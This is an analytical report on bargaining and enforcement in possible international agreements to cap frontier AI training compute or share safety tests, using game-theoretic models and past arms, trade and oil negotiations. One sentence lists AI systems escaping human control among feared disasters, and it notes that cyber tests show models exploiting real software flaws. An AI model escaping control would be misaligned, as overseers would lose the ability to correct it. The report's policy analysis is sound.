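# Enforcement and bargaining in agreements to limit frontier AI training or share safety tests

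## What an agreement on frontier AI would cover and who would sign it

An agreement on frontier AI would commit governments, AI companies or both to limit the development of the most capable AI systems or to share the results of their safety tests. In December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training existed. The United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, but nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). AI companies had signed a White House accord to police themselves, which *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (Euronews, 2026) described as "morally binding". Twenty-nine countries had signed a treaty founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization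 founded in Shanghai*).

A model is the program at the core of an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude. It consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set by training the model. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text or attempts a task, and an algorithm measures how far off the result was and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next attempt. A training run is this process from start to finish. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, and only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, have the money and machines to train them.

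A limit on frontier AI training is conceivable only because training requires so many chips. A government could hardly count data and algorithms, which fit on a disk, but the chips for a frontier training run, usually GPUs, fill large buildings and come from very few factories. Most proposed agreements therefore work by controlling hardware, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

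### Counting compute

Compute is the processing used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations performed.

Suppose that a developer owns 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is

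10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is a hardware-based count. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, compares it with a parameter-based count. A common rule of thumb for the parameter-based count is six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model of 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens then takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ FLOP, which again comes to 3 × 10²⁵. An inspector who can see both the chip records and the model can check one figure against the other, although complex model designs make the parameter-based estimate harder.

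This example is a middling run by current standards. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some sixteen times as much. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued outside an agreement, a limit set at the size of today's largest run would be one twenty-fifth the size of the largest unrestricted run after two years.

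### Limits on training

A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which an agreement forbids a run or requires permission for it. Some proposals set a separate threshold for each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban runs above a "Strict Threshold" and require approval for runs above a lower, "Monitored" one. The proposed limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collect range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 10,000-chip run would use thirty times the compute allowed by the lowest limit and a thirtieth of that allowed by the highest.

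A threshold can impose duties on developers without forbidding training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then takes on extra duties. The developer may contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not warrant it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The 10,000-chip run would exceed this threshold, but the developer could lawfully continue it.

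How an agreement counts computation matters as much as where it sets the limit. A threshold can restrict total FLOP or processing speed. Under a limit on speed alone, developers could still do more training by running their chips for longer. The cluster in the example could reach about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without extra chips by running for nine months instead of three. Much longer runs are unlikely for now. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* gives economic reasons for developers to stop at about nine months. An agreement also has to define which work counts. After pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, developers train the model further on particular skills (post-training), and they also use existing models to generate training data. If an agreement counted only pre-training, developers would have a strong incentive to shift work into the later stages. The European Commission's guidelines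 count all of this work, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and the draft treaty sets a separate limit for post-training.

Even a well-drafted compute cap would slow AI progress rather than stop it. Better data and algorithms let developers get more capable models from the same compute (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The draft treaty therefore sets its initial limit low enough that some existing models would already exceed it. This makes the treaty more robust, but presumably also makes states much less willing to sign it.

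### Shared safety tests

The other kind of agreement is to share safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely. To find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks, for instance, testers can give it real software in a sealed-off environment and record whether it finds a flaw and writes a working attack. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, cited two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in a comment published alongside *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. Song concluded that frontier models can now discover and exploit flaws in real-world software.

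Parties to a testing agreement might exchange results, methods or both. This seems to demand less than a limit on training, since nobody has to give up a training run, but it can expose sensitive information. The result of a cyberattack test warns other developers but also reveals how capable a rival's model has become. The test itself may contain material that its owner would rather keep from an adversary.

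### The parties

Both states and developers could make agreements to limit frontier AI training or share safety tests. A government can turn a treaty into law and so bind every company in its territory, including those that dislike it. Companies can move faster, but an agreement among them covers only those that join.

The United States and China are the states that matter most. Finke assumes a treaty between China and the members of NATO, with American models around seven months ahead of China's in capability. This lead gives the two countries different interests in nearly every clause of a treaty, because the United States has the most capable models and China is trying to catch up.

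States hope to lower the risk of disasters that cross borders, which Finke says include engineered pandemics, a failure of military deterrence and AI systems that escape human control. They fear losing economic growth, and the leading state also fears losing its lead. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Developers hope to gain time for safety work without falling behind. They fear that a rival outside the agreement, or one cheating inside it, will take their customers and their place at the frontier. *Pacing the Frontier* describes both companies and countries as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

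### Two problems, two tables

Even when the parties want an agreement, two difficulties remain. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, has a simple model of each.

The first issue is the choice of terms. Suppose the leader's largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower's used 10²⁶. The two countries could agree to a freeze, under which neither may exceed its own largest run, or to a common cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The freeze preserves the leader's advantage, while the common cap lets the follower close the gap. Assume both governments fear an unrestricted race enough to prefer either deal to none. Each cell of the table gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second. The payoffs are invented, and only their ranking matters.

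| | Follower backs the freeze | Follower backs the common cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader backs the freeze** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader backs the common cap** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the two sides back different deals, there is no agreement and both get nothing. Once they have settled on the same deal, neither gains by switching alone. For example, a follower that accepts the freeze gets 1, but it would get 0 if it held out for the common cap. The difficulty in this game is that each side wants the other to give way, not that either might cheat.

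This is a bargaining problem because several deals would each be better than no deal, but the parties rank those deals differently. The definition goes back to John Nash and Thomas Schelling, and the political scientist James Fearon applied it to treaties in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Fearon regards a table like this one as a minimal description of the problem. Real negotiators can usually choose among many more than two deals. They make offers over months or years, or wait for the other side to move. They seldom know the worst terms the other side would accept, which makes bluffing worthwhile.

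Suppose that two countries, A and B, have agreed on a cap that suits them equally well. Each must still decide whether to keep to it. A breach here means a secret training run above the cap.

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A breaches** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B complies, A gets 2 by complying and 3 by breaching, because a secret run puts it ahead. If B breaches, A gets −1 by complying, because it falls behind, and 0 by breaching. A therefore does better by breaching whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. It is the standard model of an enforcement problem, in which each party to a deal gains in the short run by breaking it while the others comply.

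The same temptation exists in agreements to share safety tests. A developer that withholds an alarming result keeps its customers, while a competitor that publishes one may lose some.

Countries deal with each other repeatedly, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. If A catches B cheating, A can resume large training runs too, so B may decide that a brief advantage isn't worth losing the agreement for good. The faster A detects the breach, the briefer that advantage. In Fearon's account, if a state could detect and answer a breach instantly, the other side would have no short-run gain and the enforcement problem would disappear. This is why agreements need verification, the collection and checking of evidence that parties are complying. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, see it as a way to give each country more confidence that the other is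 keeping its commitments, but caution that the available methods differ in maturity. That confidence matters more if punishment is weak. Finke expects that great powers unable to switch off one another's AI infrastructure would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Which obstacle decides

Fearon argued that states nearly always have to agree on which deal to enforce before they can enforce it. Earlier scholars had treated each international issue as only one of these problems. They modeled arms control as a prisoners' dilemma, where the problem is enforcement, and conventions on radio and air traffic as games of choosing a common standard.

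Agreements on frontier AI fit that description well. Their distributional terms, which settle who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits, include what look like technical details. For example, a limit on processing speed is easier to accept for a country whose clusters are already slow and which makes up for it with longer runs. Longer runs would not help that country under a limit on total FLOP. One side may therefore have the most reason to resist the rule that makes a cap easiest to check.

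A more general worry is that, in Fearon's model, a long time horizon makes a deal easier to keep but also makes states hold out longer for the version they prefer. Does this tension between bargaining and enforcement decide whether states reach and keep agreements on frontier AI, or do other obstacles matter more?

Hidden data centres might make any cap impossible to verify, or a secret run might bring so large an advantage that no later penalty could make up for it. A more basic obstacle is that one of the parties may not want a deal. Both tables assume that each side would prefer an agreement to an unrestricted race, but the US-China summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 gave reason to doubt this. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping called there for AI to remain under human control, while Donald Trump warned that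 regulation could hamper innovation. If a government prefers no limit to every limit on offer, neither better inspections nor better terms for sharing the burden will persuade it to sign.

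## How easier enforcement can make bargaining harder

Fearon combined bargaining and enforcement in a single model. Two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma under the chosen deal. They hold out for better terms only because they expect the deal to last.

### The two phases

A number z between 0 and 1 represents a deal. In each year that both states comply, state 1 gets z and state 2 gets 1 − z. Only two deals are available, x and y, and x is larger, so state 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y. In the dispute between the leader and the follower, state 1 can represent the leader, x the freeze and y the common cap.

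In the bargaining phase, each state decides how long to hold out for its preferred deal, and the first to give up must accept the other's choice. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Each year without a deal, the leader loses c₁ and the follower loses c₂. Fearon regards the state that loses less by waiting as the more powerful one.

The enforcement phase has the following yearly payoffs, with the leader's first:

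| | Follower complies | Follower breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader complies** | z, 1 − z | −b, a |
| **Leader breaches** | a, −b | −c₁, −c₂ |

A state that cheats while the other complies gains *a*, and the other loses *b*, which is larger than *a*. Fearon sets *a* above 1, so a state gains more in the short run by cheating than it could from any deal. If both states cheat, each again bears its cost of having no deal.

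The detection lag, D, is the time the other side needs to detect and answer a breach. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a state values later payoffs. At r = 0.1, a payoff one year away is worth about 90% of the same payoff today. When r is small, states care a lot about later payoffs, which political scientists call a long shadow of the future. Fearon assumes a harsh punishment called a grim trigger, in which both states abandon the deal forever once either detects a breach.

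### When a deal would hold

Suppose the leader is deciding whether to cheat on a deal worth z. If it complies forever, it gets z a year, which is worth z/r today. If it cheats, it gets a until the follower responds and loses c₁ a year from then on. In today's value, that comes to [a(1 − e⁻ʳᴰ) − c₁e⁻ʳᴰ]/r. The leader therefore complies if

z ≥ a(1 − e⁻ʳᴰ) − c₁e⁻ʳᴰ.

Moving the terms in e⁻ʳᴰ to one side gives (a + c₁)e⁻ʳᴰ ≥ a − z. Taking logarithms gives

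rD ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)].

The follower gets 1 − z from the deal and its cost of no deal is c₂, so its condition for complying is rD ≤ ln[(a + c₂)/(a − 1 + z)]. The deal holds only if both states would comply, so rD cannot exceed the smaller of the two logarithms.

A deal is more likely to survive when cheating is detected quickly, the states are patient, and cheating would gain them little. It also helps if they would be worse off without a deal, because losing the deal is the punishment for cheating. A powerful state is therefore harder to hold to a deal it dislikes.

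For example, suppose a = 1.5, x = 0.7, y = 0.3, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.8. These values are invented, on the assumption that an unrestricted race hurts the leader less than the follower.

| Deal | Leader complies if rD is at most | Follower complies if rD is at most | Deal holds if rD is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze (x = 0.7) | ln(1.7/0.8) ≈ 0.75 | ln(2.3/1.2) ≈ 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Common cap (y = 0.3) | ln(1.7/1.2) ≈ 0.35 | ln(2.3/0.8) ≈ 1.06 | 0.35 |

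Each state gets 0.3 from the deal it dislikes, but the follower has more to lose if the deal collapses, so it would still comply at a much longer detection lag. At r = 0.1, the freeze holds with a detection lag of up to 6.5 years, and the common cap holds with a lag of up to 3.5 years.

Those lags look implausibly long for AI. They are that long because cheating brings only about twice as much as the better deal. If a secret training run were worth far more, say a = 10, the freeze would hold only if the lag were at most 11 months, and the common cap only if it were at most six.

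### How long the states hold out

Two states that prefer different deals have reason to hold out against each other only if both deals are enforceable. If only one is, the state that dislikes it may as well accept it at once, because the deal it prefers would collapse. If neither is, the states gain nothing by holding out.

The prize in that contest is the difference between the better and the worse deal for as long as the deal lasts, or (x − y)/r in today's value. Waiting costs the leader y + c₁ a year, because it could concede and get y but instead loses c₁. Fearon looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither state would gain by changing alone, in which delay is possible. In such an equilibrium, neither state knows when the other will give up, but each knows the odds. The leader is willing to go on waiting, without being certain to, only if the follower's yearly rate of conceding,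 multiplied by the prize, equals the leader's yearly cost of waiting. The follower must therefore concede at a rate of

r(y + c₁)/(x − y).

By the same reasoning, the leader concedes at a rate of r(1 − x + c₂)/(x − y). The contest ends with the first concession, so the rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum:

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With the example's numbers, the average wait is 0.25/r years. At r = 0.1, the prize is worth 4 and the leader loses 0.5 a year by waiting, so the follower concedes at a rate of 12.5% a year. The follower loses 1.1 a year, so the leader concedes at 27.5% a year. Together they concede at 40% a year, and the average wait is 2.5 years. If r falls to 0.05, the prize doubles to 8 but the yearly losses stay the same. Each side is then willing to wait twice as long for the other to concede, and the average wait rises to five years.

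Patient states can still settle quickly. In one of Fearon's examples, the harm from having no deal is very large compared with the difference between the deals, and the states settle within a year 63% of the time, even though they discount the future by only 10% a year.

The detection lag does not appear in the formula for the wait. Better monitoring matters only because it can make another deal enforceable. At r = 0.1, the example works out as follows:

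| Detection lag | Deals that would hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6.5 years | None | No serious bargaining |
| 3.5 to 6.5 years | Freeze only | The follower accepts the freeze at once |
| Less than 3.5 years | Freeze and common cap | A contest lasting 2.5 years on average |

Suppose that new inspection methods cut the lag from five years to three. The common cap becomes enforceable, which gives the follower something to hold out for, so the two sides enter a contest instead of agreeing immediately. The expected wait is 2.5 years, and it stays the same if inspectors then cut the lag to three months. A longer shadow of the future can also make the common cap enforceable and delay agreement. With a five-year lag, lowering r from 0.1 to 0.05 does both, and the expected wait is five years.

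In this contest, each state can expect no more than it would get by conceding at once, because it is indifferent between doing that and waiting. At r = 0.1, the leader's expected payoff falls from 7 to 3 when the common cap becomes enforceable, and the follower's stays at 3. The leader would therefore have a reason to oppose the better inspections, and the follower would have little reason to pay for them. These payoffs are for the equilibrium with the most delay. In other equilibria, one side has some chance of conceding immediately, and less is lost to delay. The result also depends on the starting point, since cutting the lag from seven years to five would make the first deal possible and benefit both states.

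### Deals that states never negotiate

States that expect every deal to collapse have no reason to bargain hard over terms. Fearon expects them instead to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague declarations for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. Serious bargaining happens mainly when states already think they can enforce a deal.

This creates a selection effect. A scholar who studies a sample of treaty negotiations will find diplomats arguing about who should make concessions and seldom about cheating. But the sample omits the negotiations that fear of cheating prevented, so it can't show that such fear rarely prevents agreements. A good record of compliance can mislead in the same way. Fearon cites an argument by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom that states promise only as much as they expect to be able to enforce. His partial remedy is to study a whole issue,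 such as arms control over several decades, including the years without talks, and to ask whether leaders believed that fear of cheating was preventing a valuable deal.

Work on AI agreements has so far concentrated on enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten sort policies by whether they stop an actor from acquiring uncontrolled chips, detect capacity outside the control regime or prevent escape from it. They also propose estimating the "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. Two other works take the distributional terms of an agreement as given. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats an agreement as a choice between cooperating and racing, and assumes that mutual cooperation would roughly preserve the current balance of power. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause in which both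 countries stop advancing and keep their relative positions, which is close to the freeze in the example.

Fearon's model predicts this kind of discussion when states doubt they could detect breaches. But this discussion is among researchers, who may study monitoring simply because it is a tractable technical problem. Government discussions would be better evidence.

### How much depends on the assumptions

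The grim trigger is the least worrying assumption. Fearon chose it for convenience and reports that no substantive result depends on it, provided that the punishment does not vary with what happened in the negotiations. The numbers, however, depend on it heavily. If a breach in the example led to a two-year suspension of the deal instead of permanent collapse, the longest tolerable lag at r = 0.1 would fall from 6.5 years to about 18 months for the freeze, and from 3.5 years to about nine months for the common cap. The freeze would still be easier to enforce, and better monitoring could still start a contest.

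Restricting the states to two deals matters more, because real negotiators could set the follower's cap somewhere between the freeze and the common cap. In the example, the deal that remains enforceable at the longest lag is z = 0.65, which holds up to an rD of about 0.69. It favours the leader because the leader loses less if the deal fails. Between two equally powerful states, an even split would be the easiest to enforce.

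Fearon calls the two-deal limit probably the most restrictive assumption in the model and says that bargaining theory does not clearly predict what happens without it. If both sides know each other's payoffs and can make any offer, they typically agree at once, whatever the discount rate. If they are unsure of each other's payoffs, several outcomes are possible. If one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information and both know that a mutually beneficial deal exists, agreement becomes immediate as delay becomes less harmful to them, which is the opposite of Fearon's result. When both sides can make offers, some equilibria still have waits that grow without limit as r approaches zero. A tough state holds out to prove that it is tough, and when waiting does it little harm, it must wait longer to prove this. Governments may also stick to a few proposals because every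 new one requires them to win over ministries and interest groups again.

The basic model also assumes that each state knows the other's cost of no deal, which Fearon admits is implausible. In a second version, each state knows only its own cost, and the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2. The deals are all-or-nothing (x = 1 and y = 0). A state with cost c holds out for (1/r) × ln[c/(2(c − 1))]. At r = 0.1, a state with a cost of 2 gives up at once, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 holds out for about 17.

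Fearon gives the average time to agreement in this version as (ln 8 − 1)/r, or roughly 1.08/r. This appears to be a slip, because that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would quit, and the contest ends when the less stubborn one does. On the same assumptions, the less stubborn state quits after (1 − ln 2)/r on average, or about 0.31/r. At r = 0.1, the average wait is therefore about three years instead of eleven. The main result still holds, because the wait still doubles when r halves.

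Which state wins depends on whether the states know each other's costs. When they are unsure, the one that loses less from having no deal holds out longer and gets its way. When they know each other's costs, the reverse happens. In the worked example, the leader concedes first 69% of the time, although it is the more powerful side. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, finds the same pattern odd and shows how to remove it with a model developed by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul. Suppose each state thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will never concede. If nobody gave in at the start, the follower would become sure that it faced such an opponent sooner than the leader would, because an ordinary leader concedes at a faster rate than an ordinary follower. But in equilibrium both must become sure at the same time, which is possible only if the follower often gives in at the start. With the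 example's numbers, it does so 92% of the time.

The wait in the other 8% of cases still grows as r falls, but most of the delay is gone. Myatt (2005) similarly shows that after a small change of this kind, the side that others perceive as weaker almost always gives in immediately. However, *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) proves that such changes single out one equilibrium only if there is an upper limit on how much a player could value winning; otherwise, many remain.

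Chance events are also a problem for the version with known costs. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, let the players' payoffs during the contest vary randomly and gave them different payoffs for conceding. The equilibria with unpredictable quitting times, which Fearon's delay depends on, disappeared however small the randomness and the difference were. An AI race surely has both features. The long waits in the worked example are therefore best read as a possibility between patient states, and they are more likely if each state is unsure how much the other fears a race.

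Fearon also assumes that the time needed to detect cheating and the gain from it stay constant, but Gan argues that growing compute steadily shortens the time available to respond to a secret advance.

### Predictions for AI agreements

Several predictions follow, and AI negotiations could confirm or refute them:

- While governments doubt that they can detect breaches, they will talk about verification, sign vague declarations or avoid negotiating. A detailed treaty with numerical limits and no credible means of checking them would count against this.
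- When verification improves, the argument will shift to whose training the agreement restricts and by how much. If better verification repeatedly led to quick signatures with little dispute over terms, Fearon's mechanism would matter little for AI.
- A higher cost of no deal will shorten a standoff. If a serious AI accident raised both c₁ and c₂ by 1 in the worked example, the average wait at r = 0.1 would fall from 2.5 years to 1.1.
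- States will hold out longer over rules that they expect to be permanent than over a temporary measure.
- The state that suffers less from an unrestricted race will usually get its preferred terms. This follows only if the states are unsure of each other's costs.
- Bargaining among many parties will go faster if the others can proceed without a state that holds out. The risk of exclusion works like a higher discount rate. A coalition of AI companies could make such a threat to most of its members, but a treaty to limit frontier training could hardly leave out the United States or China.

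The vague accords and undefined incident channel of late 2026 fit the first prediction, but they are weak evidence because governments with no wish to limit AI would behave in much the same way. The effect of patience will be even harder to test. Fearon concedes that so many things affect a government's discount rate that comparing cases is problematic, and that a handful of cases would probably not reveal a systematic effect. He uses an agreement's expected duration as a rough substitute for a direct measure of patience.

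### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is deadlock, political scientists' term for a lack of common interest. A deadlocked state rejects the offers in front of it, as does a state holding out for better terms, but there are terms that the state holding out would accept. If the United States refused even a reliably inspected freeze that preserved its lead, that would suggest deadlock.

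Whether states have a common interest could depend on how dangerous they believe AI is. Finke argues that states accepted intrusive inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Finke considers it reasonable to assume a similar conviction about AI, since leading figures in AI from the United States and China signed a 2023 statement on its risks. That is a large step, because the signatories' governments may see things differently.

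A state might also reject a deal that would benefit it because it fears that its rival would gain more and later use that advantage against it. Fearon treats this "relative-gains problem" as a failure of commitment, since the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength. The problem blocks agreement only if the states cannot divide the benefits without changing the balance of power. A leading state with this fear would reject the common cap but could still accept the freeze.

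Inspections may also prevent a deal by exposing the inspected state to attack. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this danger explains the lack of arms control better than the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating. A state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides reach no agreement.

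Their theory implies that states will limit without inspections whatever they can monitor from outside, accept inspections where these expose few other secrets, and make no deal where effective inspections would expose too much. Frontier AI looks like a hard case because the chips that train a dangerous model also serve ordinary businesses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to lose the valuable civilian uses of such technology. Inspectors looking for a banned run might have to examine a lot of legitimate work. Gan's game includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the security risk of exposing other secrets.

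Neither model tests the other's explanation. Fearon's model takes the detection lag as given, so shortening it exposes no secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one side makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so nobody holds out for better terms. Negotiations could help show which explanation fits better. If talks stalled over where inspectors may go and resumed when engineers found a way to check chips without seeing the models on them, security would look like the main obstacle. If the same invention instead led to a longer dispute over the size of each country's cap, that would support Fearon's explanation.

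Domestic politics could also prevent a deal that would benefit both countries. Leaders need time to build support for an offer, as Fearon acknowledges, and a legislature may refuse to ratify the result. Coe and Vaynman reply that these domestic fights usually result from the countries' disagreement over inspections. Hawks in one country object because the other refuses inspections intrusive enough to reassure them, and it refuses because those inspections would endanger its security. But domestic change can also make agreements possible. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can lead rivals to sign. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, and rivals that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If the United States or China had a change of leadership and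 soon accepted terms it had previously rejected, and neither the technology nor the inspections on offer had changed, domestic politics would be the most likely explanation.

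## What arms, ozone and oil agreements show

In Fearon's model, states bargain hardest when they expect a deal to last. There is no AI treaty to test this on, so the evidence has to come mainly from past negotiations over weapons, trade, oil and the ozone layer.

### Arms control in the early Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed disarmament for much of the 1950s but agreed on very little. The obvious explanation is fear of cheating. The Soviets refused on-site inspections, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that arms control would be unenforceable without them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, expected inspectors to spy, and told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese will always go for the cheese. Coe and Vaynman emphasise the danger of such spying.

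Fearon thinks that the terms of a settlement were the bigger obstacle. In 1955 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supported "Open Skies", a proposal for mutual aerial inspection. He did so mainly to relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well. In a memo that June, he wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that American bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon sees this as the reasoning of a war of attrition, in which Dulles accepted the cost of the race because he expected the Soviets to back down first.

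The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, saw deadlock instead, concluding that most American officials preferred an unrestricted race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. Fearon replies that Eisenhower and Dulles found the race costly and were waiting for a better settlement, so they can't have opposed every deal. One memo can hardly settle the matter, especially since the Joint Chiefs of Staff, by Evangelista's account, did not find the race costly at all.

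The two governments had negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests without agreeing on how many inspections to allow. In July 1963 they turned to a narrower ban that left out underground tests, and they signed it within weeks. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory and resume its own in response. This resembles the case in Fearon's model where only one deal is enforceable and the states settle on it quickly. The Cuban missile crisis nine months earlier had also made both governments more afraid of failing to reach a deal, which may have mattered just as much.

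Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to count missile launchers without inspectors. In the talks that produced the SALT I agreements of 1972, the main disputes were over how many anti-missile systems each side could have and where, and which missiles would count towards the limits. Fearon adds that American officers who cited monitoring as their objection often really disliked the terms. The argument moved from monitoring to terms as monitoring improved, which is good evidence for the model's prediction that bargaining becomes the main difficulty once states can monitor a deal. But SALT I does not show that better monitoring delayed a deal, because without satellites there would probably have been no missile limits to sign.

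AI talks would resemble this contest in that two countries lead, the stakes are very high, and an American official who expected China to run short of chips could reason as Dulles did. However, missiles belonged to governments and had no commercial use, whereas private companies own most frontier AI clusters and earn money from them. Missile silos also take years to build and are visible to satellites during that time, while a training run can finish in three months.

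### Trade talks

Cheating seldom held up trade deals. Governments negotiated tariff cuts in long rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and Fearon finds that the last three rounds stalled mainly over who would make the necessary concessions. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive offers came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. The negotiators' own deadlines had achieved little. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let even the congressional deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments bargained this hard because they expected the result to bind them.

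The Kennedy Round of trade talks took about three years. The Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO) with much stronger enforcement, took more than seven. The difference is consistent with Fearon's model, but the Uruguay Round also involved more countries and more subjects, either of which could explain the extra time.

More broadly, Fearon compares agreements that states expect to be permanent with those they expect to be brief. Russia and Japan have left their dispute over the Kuril Islands unresolved for decades, though both lose trade and investment as a result, while finance ministries quickly agree on joint interventions in currency markets. These cases also fit the pattern, but territory is harder to divide than a currency intervention and matters more to voters. Fearon offers all this as a preliminary assessment, which seems right, because the cases make hard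 bargaining over enforceable deals look common but do not isolate the effect of patience.

AI resembles trade in its commercial value and in the number of companies that would lobby over the terms of an agreement. But delay would do much more harm. Tariffs stayed roughly the same during trade negotiations. If the compute used in frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would grow 125-fold during a three-year negotiation, about the length of the Kennedy Round.

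### A laboratory test of a related problem

Giving more weight to the future can also worsen a commitment problem, because a state that expects its rival to grow stronger may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Fearon modelled this in 1995, separately from his work on bargaining and enforcement. Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested the 1995 model on 72 students.

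The students played in pairs. In each round, player A proposed how to divide a prize worth one point, or one dollar. If player B accepted, they divided it that way and might go on to another round. If B refused, each paid 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for that round and all later ones. B had a 70% chance of winning the lottery if it was held in the first round and a 30% chance if it was held later. The chance of each further round was 30% for half of the students and 70% for the other half.

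If the chance of another round is 70%, B should refuse every offer. Even if A offers the entire prize in the first round, B can expect about 2.13 points by refusing but about 1.56 by accepting, because a stronger A will offer only 0.24 in each later round. If the chance is 30%, B can expect 0.8 points by refusing and should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

Each student played 11 opponents and then repeated the whole series. These are the shares of first-round offers that B refused:

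| | 70% chance of another round | 30% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| First series, all offers | 54% | 55% |
| Second series, all offers | 63% | 51% |
| Second series, offers of 0.7 or more | 61% | 35% |

Across all offers, the first series shows no effect and the second shows a suggestive difference (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test). Among generous offers in the second series, the difference is clear (p < 0.01). Tingley attributes the change between the series to learning. In theory, the refusal rates should have been 100% and zero, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

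Players in this game cannot hold out for a better offer, because a refusal ends the bargaining for good, so the experiment does not test Fearon's tension between bargaining and enforcement. The closest AI parallel to the experiment is a leader that rejects a common cap because it fears the follower's future strength. But governments could agree to a freeze, while the students could do nothing about the coming shift in power. Governments may also behave differently from students playing for about $20.

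### Oil quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets production quotas for its members. In principle, lower production raises the price of oil for all of them, but each gains by pumping more than its share. Members therefore have to agree on how to divide total production and then hold one another to their quotas. Blaydes (2004), in *Rewarding Impatience*, applied a simple version of Fearon's model to this problem and concluded that, within a certain range, states that discount the future more heavily get better terms.

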